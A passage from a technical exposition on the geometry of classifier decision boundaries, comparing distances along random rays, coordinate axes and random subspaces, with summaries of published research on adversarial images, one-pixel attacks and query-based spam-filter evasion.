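This ray would never cross a flat boundary. Since nearly all random rays are close to perpendicular, nearly all of them now cross at about 10R. For d = 3,072, 95% cross between 8.4R and 11.8R. Raising the dimension to 150,528 concentrates the distances more tightly around 10R, so the typical distance no longer grows with √d.

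A sphere of radius ρ bends away from its tangent plane by about s²/(2ρ) at a sideways distance s. With ρ = 50R and s = 10R, this is R, so the surface curves far enough to meet the ray. A ray with an alignment of 0.018 gets only 0.18R closer to the tangent plane over the same distance.

Much gentler curvature still matters. With ρ = 500R, the surface is only 0.1R from its tangent plane at a sideways distance of 10R and would look flat in most plots, but a perpendicular ray crosses it at 32R. With ρ at about 3,400R, the surface is R from its tangent plane at a sideways distance of 82R, which is the median crossing distance for a flat boundary.

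Now let the ball be the other class's decision region, with x outside it, again at distance R from the surface. R and the tangent plane are the same as before, but a ray hits the ball only if its alignment is at least 0.197. For d = 3,072, the probability of this is below 2 × 10⁻²⁸ by the cap bound. Compared with a flat boundary, one that curves around x shortens the distance along a random ray, while one that curves away lengthens it or makes the ray miss. Fawzi and colleagues encountered the second case with one type of support vector machine. It often confined one class to "small pockets", so the distance from outside could be infinite, and they gave no random-noise distance for it.

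A real boundary can curve around x in some directions and away from it in others. A random ray has a small component in every direction, so the effect of curvature on the distance to the boundary along the ray depends roughly on the mean curvature, which is the average of the curvatures over all directions along the boundary. Curvatures of opposite sign cancel in this average, and strong curvature in only a few directions changes it little.

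*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gives a condition under which the √d law survives curvature. For each point on the boundary, the paper considers the largest ball that fits inside a decision region and touches the boundary at that point, then takes the smallest radius over all points. For a single random direction, this radius must be at least 5dR times a constant no smaller than 1. (For the best direction in a random subspace of dimension m, the law becomes √(d/m) and the condition is weaker.) For d = 3,072, the radius must be at least 15,360R, so the ball of radius 50R is too small by a factor of more than 300. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it depends on the worst point of the boundary, whereas distances along random rays depend on averages.

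To see how curved real boundaries were, they plotted them for three image classifiers in planes spanned by the direction to the nearest boundary point and a random direction. The boundaries curved very little, except where those with two other classes met.

Franceschi and colleagues replace the condition on curvature with one on position. Near x, the boundary must stay between two planes parallel to its tangent plane, at distances (1 − γ)R and (1 + γ)R from x. The bounds for linear classifiers then hold to within the factors 1 − γ and 1 + γ. However, the condition must hold as far out as the random crossings. A spherical boundary would need a radius of about 34,000R to stay within 0.1R of its tangent plane out to 82R. Franceschi and colleagues add that the condition only needs to hold with high probability, so the boundary may bend sharply in a few places.

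They tested these predictions on VGG-19, a 19-layer network for ImageNet photographs. They first fitted the one constant in a formula to a linear digit classifier. On 200 images, the formula closely matched the noise level at which 1.5% of random perturbations changed VGG-19's label, for every norm they tried. On 30,000 images, they added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels. The theory puts the Euclidean noise level that changes the label 15% of the time between ½√d and 2√d times R, or 194R and 776R if d = 150,528. The measured level was roughly within this range for most images, but above it for some with many white pixels. If the network's boundary had wrapped around these images like the ball of radius 50R, the level would have been about 10R. The values of R are upper bounds because they came from an attack, so the true multiples of R may be even larger.

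The same theory predicts how coarsely one can round an image before its label changes, since rounding errors resemble uniform random noise. In a test of 8,000 ImageNet images, most kept their label at 3 bits per value, or eight brightness levels, even though the distortion was obvious.

### Measurements around natural and adversarial images

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, used random rays to compare the surroundings of natural and adversarial images. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose 1,000 random, mutually perpendicular directions and searched along each until the label changed. For MNIST, they used 784 such directions, the most a 784-dimensional space allows, and searched each both ways, for a total of 1,568 rays. They recorded the distance to the boundary as an RMS change per coordinate, and the class on the other side.

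Making the directions exactly perpendicular changes little for CIFAR-10, because random directions are nearly perpendicular anyway. For MNIST, it guarantees that some ray crosses a flat boundary within 28R. The squared alignments of a complete set of 784 perpendicular directions with n add up to 1, so at least one direction has an alignment of 1/28 or more. The best ray typically crosses such a boundary at about 8R, compared with the expected 17R calculated above for CIFAR-10. The minimum distances that He and colleagues report are therefore minima over random rays, not estimates of R.

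The CIFAR-10 scan checked points 2 brightness levels apart along each ray, which was fine enough to detect an ordinary boundary crossing but could miss narrow intervals. An attack had found adversarial examples at an average distance of only 0.82 levels, but on a flat boundary, even the closest crossing among 1,000 random rays would be about 14 levels away.

The clearest difference appeared around adversarial examples that an attack had placed just across the boundary. A small perturbation in almost any direction restored the original class, whereas with a flat boundary only half the directions could do this. The boundary must therefore wrap around these examples, leaving them in pockets of the wrong class. A defence called region classification uses this by taking a majority vote over random perturbations of the input. With 100 perturbations per image, it restored the correct label for 95%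 of these examples on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. The vote can succeed even if the boundary bends only slightly on average, because the original class then occupies more than half the directions. The result is therefore compatible with the nearly flat boundaries that Franceschi and colleagues inferred for VGG-19.

He and colleagues designed an attack, OptMargin, that places its examples a little deeper in the wrong region. On CIFAR-10 this raised the average perturbation from 0.82 to 1.13 levels per coordinate, but region classification recovered only 5% of the labels. This small increase was enough because the input space has so many dimensions. If the boundary is flat and the extra 0.31 levels are perpendicular to it, the example lies 0.31 × √3072, or 17, levels of Euclidean distance behind the boundary. Region classification adds noise of up to 5.1 levels to each coordinate, which moves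 the image by about 163 levels in total but only about 3 towards or away from the boundary.

Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training did not always change random-ray distances and R in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, it moved the boundary further from natural images in random directions, and the attack's average perturbation rose from 0.82 to 3.83 levels. On MNIST, the attack's perturbation also rose, from 0.073 to 0.088 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the boundary moved closer in random directions. Distances to a flat boundary all scale with R, so the shape of the boundary must have changed too. An evaluator who used only random rays would have concluded that adversarial training had made the MNIST network less robust.

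Even the deeper examples differed from natural images in their surroundings. Natural images were still more robust to random noise, and rays from adversarial examples more often led into a single class. He et al. trained a small network to detect adversarial examples from the sorted distances and the mix of neighbouring classes. On the ordinary MNIST network, it wrongly flagged 9.6% of natural images and missed 7.2% of OptMargin examples. When they trained it only on examples close to the boundary, it missed 74.1% of OptMargin examples. They left open whether a better attack could imitate the surroundings of a natural image. The measurement was also slow, taking up to about 70 seconds per image for 1,000 directions.

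Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the decision boundary in CIFAR-10 networks, near each of 50 test images, in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. Curvature was smaller within random subspaces than within subspaces built from successful attack directions, as one would expect if random directions average over many bends. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

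In ordinarily trained networks, the mean curvature near natural images tended to be negative. The paper describes negative curvature as the boundary "bowing outward", which is ambiguous. But it also notes that positive curvature at the closest boundary point requires a radius of curvature larger than the distance to x, which is true only if positive means wrapping around x. On that reading, the boundary of an ordinary network tends to bend away from natural images, which fits the pockets that He and colleagues found from the other side. Random rays from a natural image would then cross even later than the √d law predicts, and more than half of them would miss the nearby boundary.

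## Axis-aligned directions compared with random ones

A search can change one input coordinate at a time instead of drawing directions at random. Each coordinate can go up or down, so there are 2d axis-aligned directions, or 6,144 for a 32 × 32 colour image, and a program can try them all. How close their crossings come to R depends on the norm and on how the classifier spreads its weight over the coordinates.

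### The distance along an axis

Let the boundary be flat, with f labelling a point z by the sign of w·z + b. At x this expression has magnitude R‖w‖. Changing coordinate i by t changes it by t·wᵢ, so a search that tries both signs of t finds a crossing at distance

R‖w‖/|wᵢ|,

or no crossing if wᵢ is 0. For the line 3z₁ + 4z₂ = 0 with R = 1, the length of w is 5 and the two distances are 5/3 and 5/4, the same 1.67 and 1.25 as in the first section.

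The alignment of axis i with the closest direction is |wᵢ|/‖w‖. The squares of these d alignments add up to 1, so the largest square is at least their average, 1/d. At least one axis therefore has an alignment of 1/√d or more, and moving along it crosses the boundary within a distance of √d·R. This holds for every w, and the bound is reached exactly when all weights have the same absolute value.

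Independent random lines don't guarantee a crossing within √d·R, because any finite number of them could all be nearly parallel to the boundary. A complete set of perpendicular directions, such as the 784 that He and colleagues used for MNIST, does guarantee one. In practice this makes almost no difference. For d = 3,072, the probability that 3,072 random lines all cross beyond √d·R is about 10⁻⁵⁰⁹. Their shortest crossing is typically at 15R, much closer than the 55R that the axes guarantee. The axes can do better than 15R only if the weights are uneven.

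### Concentrated and evenly spread weights

If k coordinates have weights of equal size and the rest have weight zero, the axes of those k coordinates cross the boundary at distance √k·R, and the other axes never cross it.

| Coordinates with weight, k | Shortest crossing on an axis | Share of the 3,072 axes that cross |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 0.03% |
| 10 | 3.2R | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10R | 3% |
| 1,000 | 32R | 33% |
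| 3,072 | 55R | 100% |

Random lines are not biased towards any coordinate, so a search along 3,072 of them typically reaches 15R in every row. Searching along all the axes is therefore better than searching along random lines if fewer than about 225 coordinates carry the weight, and worse otherwise.

The order reverses when the search is limited to one line. If a single coordinate has all the weight, a randomly chosen axis has a 1 in 3,072 chance of crossing the decision boundary at distance R, and otherwise never crosses it, while a random line crosses it at a median distance of 82R. If the weights are equal in magnitude, every axis crosses at 55R, which is closer than the median for a random line.

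All these differences disappear if the normal points in a random direction. The alignment depends only on the angle between the search direction and the normal, so it doesn't matter which of the two is random. The largest of the 3,072 coordinates of a random unit vector is typically 3.7/√d, so the boundary is typically 15R away along the best axis, the same as along the best random line. Axes differ from random directions only if training has tied the boundary to individual coordinates. That is plausible for a spam filter, where each coordinate stands for a word and a few words can strongly indicate spam. It is less obvious for images, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.

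### How the norm changes the comparison

So far, distance has meant Euclidean distance. Nelson and colleagues give the general formula for a flat boundary: the smallest perturbation that reaches it has ℓp norm R‖w‖₂/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. A change to a single coordinate has the same size in every norm, so the best axis always costs R‖w‖₂ divided by the largest |wᵢ|. Dividing this by the optimum shows how much the axis search loses:

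- In ℓ1 it loses nothing, for any w.
- In ℓ2 the ratio is ‖w‖₂/‖w‖_∞, which lies between 1 and √d.
- In ℓ∞ the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖_∞, which lies between 1 and d.

For a linear classifier, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary changes only the most heavily weighted coordinate, whereas the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation changes all coordinates equally. If there are four weights of 1 and the score must change by 2 to reach the boundary, an axis search changes one coordinate by 2, which matches the smallest possible ℓ1 norm. But changing all four coordinates by 0.5 also reaches the boundary, with an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.5. The axis search therefore overestimates the smallest ℓ2 norm by a factor of 2 and the smallest ℓ∞ norm by a factor of 4.

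The next table gives the distance found divided by the optimal distance when all weights have the same size. Each random search uses a single direction and looks both ways along it, and the values are medians for large d. For ℓ∞, the random direction is a sign direction.

| Norm | Best axis | Random direction | Best axis, d = 3,072 | Random direction, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1.18√d | 1 | 66 |
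| ℓ2 | √d | 1.48√d | 55 | 82 |
| ℓ∞ | d | 1.48√d | 3,072 | 82 |

All three entries for random directions follow from the median Euclidean distance of 1.48√d·R. A random unit vector has an ℓ1 norm of about 0.80√d, so the ℓ1 distance is 1.18d·R, compared with an optimum of √d·R. A random sign direction changes every coordinate by 1.48R, compared with R/√d for the ℓ∞ optimum. A uniformly random direction would have a larger ℓ∞ distance, about 300 times the optimum instead of 82 times, because its largest coordinate is typically 3.7 times the RMS size.

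If one coordinate has all the weight, the optimum is the same in all three norms, and searching along that coordinate's axis finds it. The perturbation along a random direction is about 3,600 times the optimal size in ℓ1 and 82 times in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, a random sign direction also finds the optimum, because it changes the one relevant coordinate by as much as any other. For these two extremes, the median ℓ∞ perturbation along a sign direction is therefore at most about 1.48√d times the optimum, which makes sign directions a natural starting point for ℓ∞ searches that then optimise them.

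### The limited range of a pixel

Coordinates can take any value in these calculations, but pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose a small colour image has evenly spread weights and R = 0.1. This is a realistic distance. The attack that He and colleagues ran on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network changed values by 0.82 levels on average, a Euclidean distance of about 0.18.

An axis search would have to change one value by 5.5 to reach the boundary, but a value can change by at most 1, or by 0.5 if it starts in the middle of the range. All 6,144 axis rays therefore leave the box without a label change, and the search returns an infinite distance for an image that is 0.1 from the boundary. Clipping doesn't help, because a clipped axis ray stops at the edge of the box.

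The search has to go further along the median random line, to a Euclidean distance of 8.2, but the change is spread over all the coordinates. The RMS change is 0.15 per value, and the largest is typically about 0.55. Clipping reduces some of these changes, mostly in very dark or very bright pixels, but most stay within the valid pixel range.

Moving along an axis reaches a flat boundary inside the box only if the axis's alignment is at least R divided by the distance its coordinate can move. With R = 0.1 and a full unit of room, the alignment must be at least 0.1, equivalent to 1% of the squared weight, so at most 100 coordinates can qualify. With half a unit of room, the minimum rises to 4% of the squared weight, and at most 25 coordinates can qualify. If the weights are even, at least six values have to change together, each by up to a full unit.

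One-pixel attacks are the best-known experiments of this kind. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2019) used an evolutionary algorithm guided by the network's class probabilities to choose the pixel's position and colour. Changing one pixel could change the label of 68% of images on average across three CIFAR-10 networks, and of 16% on a network for ImageNet photographs.

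One colour pixel has three values, so this attack moves along combinations of three axes and reaches further than it could along one. It can succeed even if the network doesn't depend unusually strongly on particular pixels. Suppose the boundary is flat, its normal is randomly oriented, and every value has a full unit of room. The best of the 1,024 pixels in a small image can then typically reach a boundary at R = 0.12. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, but each has a much smaller share of the weight, and the best one reaches only R = 0.02. The lower success rate on ImageNet is consistent with this, although the networks also differed.

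Later attacks usually change several pixels. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) selects them by random search and still uses the network's scores. The attack in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) uses only the predicted labels. It starts from an image of another class and restores as many of the original image's pixels as it can while keeping the label wrong.

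### Recovering a linear classifier from axis distances

Axis searches are older than adversarial images. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who wants to get a message past a filter with as few changes as possible. The spammer has one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can send test messages to see which get through. Lowd and Meek measured changes with a weighted ℓ1 norm, so removing the product's name can count for more than removing an ordinary word.

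For a linear filter with continuous features, the cheapest solution is to change only the feature with the largest ratio of weight to cost. Lowd and Meek find it as follows:

1. Change the features of the blocked message one at a time to match the accepted one. At some point the label changes, and the feature changed last must have a non-zero weight. This takes at most d queries.
2. Bisect along that feature to get very close to the boundary on the accepted side, then step one unit further into the accepted region. Taking the weight of this feature as the unit, the gap to the boundary is now almost exactly 1.
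3. From this point, search along every other axis in both directions. If axis i crosses the boundary at distance gᵢ, the weight of feature i has magnitude 1/gᵢ. If there is no crossing within a preset limit, treat the weight as zero.
4. Go back to the blocked message and search along the feature with the best ratio.

The search provably finds an adversarial example whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε > 0, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

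Step 3 uses the axis-distance formula in reverse, and the same idea gives the Euclidean distance. If axis i crosses a flat boundary at distance gᵢ from x, its alignment is R/gᵢ. The squared alignments add up to 1, so

R = 1/√(1/g₁² + 1/g₂² + … + 1/g_d²).

For the line with crossings at 5/3 and 5/4, the sum is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so R = 1. The alignments and the sign of each crossing also give the direction of the closest boundary point. A complete axis search can determine R exactly, even when the shortest crossing distance it finds is 55 times R. This requires the boundary to stay flat out to the axis crossings, and for an image most of those crossings lie outside the pixel box.

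Real spam filters usually record only whether a word is present, which limits the range of each coordinate even more than a pixel box does. The spammer can flip each feature only once, and so generally has to change several. Lowd and Meek show that with such features, even determining whether a given one ever affects the label is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. For example, suppose one feature has weight 0.5 and all the other weights and the threshold are whole numbers. That feature affects the label only if some subset of the other weights adds up exactly to the threshold, and deciding whether such a subset exists is a well-known hard problem.

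If every change counts equally, the spammer can still find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Starting from the accepted message, the algorithm undoes any single change that isn't needed, and replaces any two changes with one new change if the message still passes. It stops when neither step works. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would have more effect than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, so the algorithm would have replaced those two instead of stopping.

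Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. The attacker could add or remove words from a given list. The table shows medians over 1,000 runs for each combination, excluding runs in which step 1 failed.

| Filter | Word list | Words changed | Cost relative to optimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
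| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

No run exceeded 1.5 times the optimum. Evading the maximum entropy filter took fewer changes because more of its weights were large. This is the same effect as in the table for k coordinates, where concentrated weight brings the axis crossings closer. Step 1 failed in 16% of runs for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy because the attacker could only swap words in the body of the message. The algorithm also needs many queries for an attacker who has to send real emails, though Lowd and Meek note that they designed it to be easy to analyse and that knowledge of the domain would reduce the number of queries.

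### Multi-line search

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the result to curved boundaries and no longer needs to estimate the weights. It assumes two labels and a convex decision region around x. Its multi-line search runs a binary search along all 2d axis directions together. The search tracks an ℓ1 distance a, within which no label changes, and an ℓ1 distance b, at which it has found a misclassified point.

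1. Query the axis points at distance √(ab) from x, one direction after another, and stop at the first label change.
2. If a label changes, √(ab) becomes the new b. Discard every direction that still had the correct label at this distance.
3. If no label changes in any direction, √(ab) becomes the new a.
4. Repeat until b is at most (1 + ε)a.

Step 3 relies on convexity. Any change with ℓ1 norm C is a weighted average of axis changes of size C. For example, the change (0.3, −0.5, 0.2) has ℓ1 norm 1 and equals 0.3 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, −1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 0, 1). If all three axis points keep the correct label, their weighted average does too, because the region with that label is convex. So if all 2d axis points at distance C keep the correct label, every point within ℓ1 distance C does too. Convexity also makes it safe to discard directions in step 2, because a ray from x cannot leave a convex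 region and return to it.

The search gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest label change using labels alone, which is possible only because convexity is assumed.

Let L be the number of bisection steps that one ray needs. Multi-line search takes at most 2dL queries. With a starting interval from 0.01 to 10 and a tolerance of 1%, L is 10, so a small colour image needs at most 61,440 queries. Nelson and colleagues improve the worst case by bisecting a single direction for K steps, then testing all the others at the lower end of the resulting interval. Each round either shrinks the interval substantially or eliminates at least one direction. With K close to √L, the number of queries grows like L + √L·d instead of L·d. The gain is modest when L is small, as in the example, where their bound with K = 4 is about 49,000 queries.

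These counts assume a classifier whose outputs prolong the search as much as possible. A fixed classifier takes fewer queries if the search tries the directions in random order, tests each one just inside the closest crossing found so far, and bisects only if the label changes there. The i-th direction has a closer crossing than all earlier ones with probability 1/i, so 6,144 directions produce only about nine improvements on average. The total is then around 6,240 queries, nearly all of them single tests.

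No method can do much better than that. Nelson and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least d queries in the worst case, and at least L. With d queries or fewer, all the points that kept their label lie in one flat slice of the space. A region that is very thin on one side of this slice would give the same query results as a large round one, but its boundary would be much closer to x.

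For linear classifiers, they also suggest in the preprint halving the number of directions by searching each axis only towards a known misclassified point. This shortcut can miss the best axis. Suppose x is the origin, the label changes where 2z₁ + z₂ reaches 2, and the known misclassified point is (−1, 10). The shortcut only decreases z₁ and increases z₂, so it finds the crossing at z₂ = 2 but misses the closer one at z₁ = 1.

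### Why Euclidean distance is harder

The axis points at distance C are the corners of an ℓ1 ball, and convexity guarantees the correct label only inside this ball. The largest Euclidean ball that fits inside it has radius C/√d. If the label in 3,072 dimensions stays the same up to distance 5.5 along every axis and changes just beyond that along one, R lies between 0.1 and 5.5. For ℓ∞, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of d. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the 2d axis directions are enough to approximate the optimum within a factor of just over √d in ℓ2 and just over d in ℓ∞.

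Measuring the distance to the boundary along each axis separately can narrow the range. The formula for R that is exact for a flat boundary gives a lower bound for any convex region around x, if gᵢ is the shorter of the two distances along axis i. Suppose the boundary is 5.5 away along one axis and 55 away along the other 3,071. The formula then shows that R is at least 0.98, whereas C/√d gives a lower bound of only 0.1. If the distance is the same along every axis, the two bounds are equal.

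Adding more directions helps very little. Suppose the region is a ball of radius C around x, possibly with one flat slice cut off at distance R = C/(1 + ε). To notice the cut, a search has to query a point in the missing slice, and for that it needs a ray whose direction has an alignment of at least 1/(1 + ε) with the direction of the cut. Ruling out a cut anywhere means covering the whole sphere of directions with caps of this size. From this Nelson and colleagues derive that any algorithm that guarantees a Euclidean distance within a factor 1 + ε of R needs at least

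((1 + ε)²/((1 + ε)² − 1))^((d−2)/2)

queries in the worst case, if the search starts with bounds further apart than this factor. The table compares this minimum with the number of random rays that have an even chance of crossing a flat boundary within the same multiple of R.

| Accuracy, as a multiple of R | Minimum queries for any algorithm, d = 3,072 | Random rays for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
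| 2 | 6 × 10¹⁹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁹³ |
| 5 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 10 | 5 million | 50 million |
| 20 | 47 | 250 |
| 55 | 2 | 4 |

The two columns are close because both depend on the share of the sphere that a cap covers. For this worst-case region, choosing queries cleverly improves on random rays by at most a few factors of ten. The exact formula for R from d axis distances doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the whole boundary is one flat surface. In the ball with a slice cut off, most axis crossings lie on the round part and give no information about the slice.

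The same paper proves exponential lower bounds on the number of queries for the other norms with p above 1, but only for close approximations. For ℓ∞, the bounds apply to factors below 2, and getting within a factor of 1.5 when d = 3,072 would take at least 2²⁵¹ queries. Nelson and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists for factors between 2 and d.

### When the misclassified region is convex

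If the convex region is instead the misclassified one, axis rays can miss it entirely, even in ℓ1. For example, suppose x is the origin of the plane and the other label occupies a disc of radius 0.5 around (1, 1). The disc is 0.91 from x, but all four axis rays stay at least 0.5 from its edge. In 3,072 dimensions, if a ball's nearest point is at distance R from x and its centre lies in a direction with coordinates of equal magnitude, the axes miss the ball unless its radius is at least about 6,100R.

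For this case, Nelson and colleagues start the search at a known misclassified point rather than at x. To test whether the misclassified region comes within distance C of x, they use a randomised method by Bertsimas and Vempala. It repeatedly picks a random line through the current point and moves to a random position on the part of that line inside the region. After enough steps, the positions are spread evenly over the region. If one of them is within C of x, the test succeeds. Otherwise, the method averages many positions to find the middle of the region, cuts the region there with a plane, and keeps the side that contains the ball of radius C around x. Each cut removes at least a third of the volume with high probability. After enough cuts without success, the region almost certainly doesn't reach the ball.

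This takes on the order of d⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is polynomial, but for d = 3,072 it comes to about 3 × 10¹⁷ queries, or more than 8,000 years at a million queries per second. The method works for every convex cost, including Euclidean distance. So Euclidean distance is hard to approximate closely when the region around x is convex, but it can be approximated with a polynomial number of queries when the other region is convex.

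Neither assumption fits an image network well, because the boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured curve both ways at the same point. *Classifier Evasion*, a position paper on open problems by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, argues that an efficient search with a guarantee seems impossible for such classifiers unless it can exploit some further structure. If the misclassified region has several separate pieces, one of them could be arbitrarily close to x without affecting any of the labels queried so far.

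## Directions confined to a subspace

The searches described so far test each direction separately and keep the shortest crossing. A search can also combine m independent directions. Their combinations form a subspace of dimension m, and the boundary is usually much closer along the best combination than along any of the m original rays. The table shows this for a flat boundary and random directions in 3,072 dimensions.

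| Random directions, m | Best single ray | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37R | 18R |
| 100 | 23R | 5.5R |
| 1,000 | 17R | 1.75R |
| 3,072 | 16R | R |

### The distance within a subspace

Let n be the unit vector from x towards the closest point of a flat boundary, which lies at distance R, and let S be a subspace of dimension m. Let Pn be the projection of n onto S. The rest of n is perpendicular to S, so the alignment n·θ of any direction θ in S equals Pn·θ. This is largest when θ points along Pn, where it equals ‖Pn‖. The shortest distance to the boundary within S is therefore R/‖Pn‖.

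Suppose n = (2, 3, 6)/7 and R = 1, and the search may change only the first two coordinates. Then Pn = (2/7, 3/7) has length 0.515, and the distance to the boundary within this subspace is 1/0.515 = 1.94. Searches along the two axes cross the boundary at distances g₁ = 3.5 and g₂ = 2.33, and the formula 1/√(1/g₁² + 1/g₂²) from the previous section also gives 1.94. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore compute the subspace distance from m perpendicular searches, provided the boundary stays flat out to those crossings.

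For a random subspace, only its angle to n matters, so we can fix S as the first m coordinates and let n be random instead. The squares of n's coordinates average 1/d each, so ‖Pn‖² averages m/d, and the typical distance is

√(d/m) · R.

For m = 1, this is the √d law for a single ray. If m is 1% of d, the distance is 10R for any d. When d = 3,072, such a subspace has 31 dimensions, and about two thirds of these subspaces give a distance within roughly 13% of 10R. When d = 150,528, it has 1,505 dimensions, and the typical deviation from 10R is only 2%.

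### Bounds for flat and curved boundaries

Fawzi and colleagues proved this law in their 2016 paper. Their first theorem covers affine classifiers, where each class's score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the boundary between any two classes is flat. Let R_S be the distance to the nearest label change within a random subspace S, L the number of classes, and δ a small positive number. With probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)δ,

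√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · R ≤ R_S ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · R, where

1/ζ₁ = 1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m,

1/ζ₂ = max( δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m))) ).

Neither ζ₁ nor ζ₂ depends on d, and both approach 1 as m grows. For δ = 0.05 and m of at least 250, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3. The guarantee weakens as the number of classes increases, because any one of them might be unusually close within S. With ten classes and δ = 0.05, the stated probability is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Choosing a smaller δ fixes this and widens the bounds only slightly. For 1,000 classes, d = 150,528 and m = 1,505, a probability of 95% requires δ = 0.000025, and R_S then lies between 9.2R and 11.0R.

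The second theorem allows the boundary between two classes to curve. Let ρ be the radius of the smallest of the touching balls described earlier, and let c = ζ₂(d/m)R/ρ. If c is at most 0.2, then with probability above 1 − 4δ,

(1 − 0.625c) · √ζ₁ · √(d/m) · R ≤ R_S ≤ (1 + 2.25c) · √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · R.

At c = 0.2, curvature widens the bounds, multiplying the lower one by 0.875 and the upper one by 1.45. For d = 150,528, m = 1,505 and a probability of 95%, the condition requires ρ to be at least about 560R. A corollary extends the result to many classes, leaving out those too far away to matter. The corollary applies the condition to one pair of classes at a time, so sharp corners where three decision regions meet don't violate it.

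The ball of radius 50R from the section on random directions violates the condition, so the distances change. If x is inside the ball, a direction with alignment 0.1 reaches the surface at 6.2R instead of 10R. If x is outside and the ball is the other class's region, a single random ray practically never hits the ball, but a random subspace typically contains a direction that does once its dimension m is about 4% of d, or 120 when d is 3,072.

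Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four trained networks. For each of 1,000 random images, they drew a new subspace, used an attack to estimate R_S and R, and divided R_S/R by the predicted √(d/m). The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these quotients.

| Network | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/36 | m/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
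| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

With 1,505 dimensions, an exactly flat boundary would give 1.00 ± 0.02, so the agreement is close but not perfect. The 4% excess could mean that the boundary bends slightly away from the images, or that the attack is slightly worse at finding the boundary within a subspace. These networks are also at least ten years old.

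A further demonstration used a subspace built from shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The subspace had one dimension for every 228 in the image. For a random subspace of this size, the law predicts a distance of 15R. The best combination of the words changed the label to "pineapple", and the perturbed image looked the same as the original.

### Random coordinates and other norms

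Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how often an attack succeeded when it could change only m coordinates, chosen at random for each image. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input along the gradient of a loss function and pulls it back whenever the perturbation exceeds a budget ε. They attacked a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet, which they tested on 10,000 images.

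Success dropped substantially only when the attack could change fewer than about 10% of the coordinates. Each subspace dimension m gave a different curve of success against ε, and smaller subspaces needed larger budgets. The curves almost coincided when ε was multiplied by m/d for ℓ∞ budgets and by √(m/d) for ℓ2 budgets, the latter being the law given above.

A flat boundary explains both. In the previous section's formula for the smallest ℓp perturbation, R‖w‖₂/‖w‖_q with 1/p + 1/q = 1, the denominator now includes only the weights of the coordinates that the attack may change. On average, a random choice of m coordinates contains a fraction m/d of the sum of the |wᵢ|^q, so the smallest perturbation grows by a factor of about (d/m)^(1/q). With 1% of the coordinates, this factor is 10 in ℓ2 and 100 in ℓ∞. If changing every coordinate by one brightness level is just enough to fool the classifier,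 an attack on a random 1% of the coordinates has to change each of them by about 100 levels, and many pixels are too close to the end of the brightness range for that.

The ℓ∞ factor applies only to subspaces spanned by coordinate axes. A uniformly random subspace of the same dimension spreads its perturbations over the whole image. If all weights have the same magnitude and d = 3,072, the best Euclidean direction in such a subspace needs an ℓ∞ perturbation less than 40 times the smallest one. For the ℓ2 norm, Godfrey and colleagues also tried uniformly random subspaces on MNIST and got results similar to those for random coordinates.

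For coordinates, the law also requires the weight to be spread across many of them. If ten coordinates held all the weight, a random 1% of the coordinates would miss all ten about 90% of the time, and then no budget would be enough. The curves coincide, which suggests that these networks do not depend on only a few coordinates.

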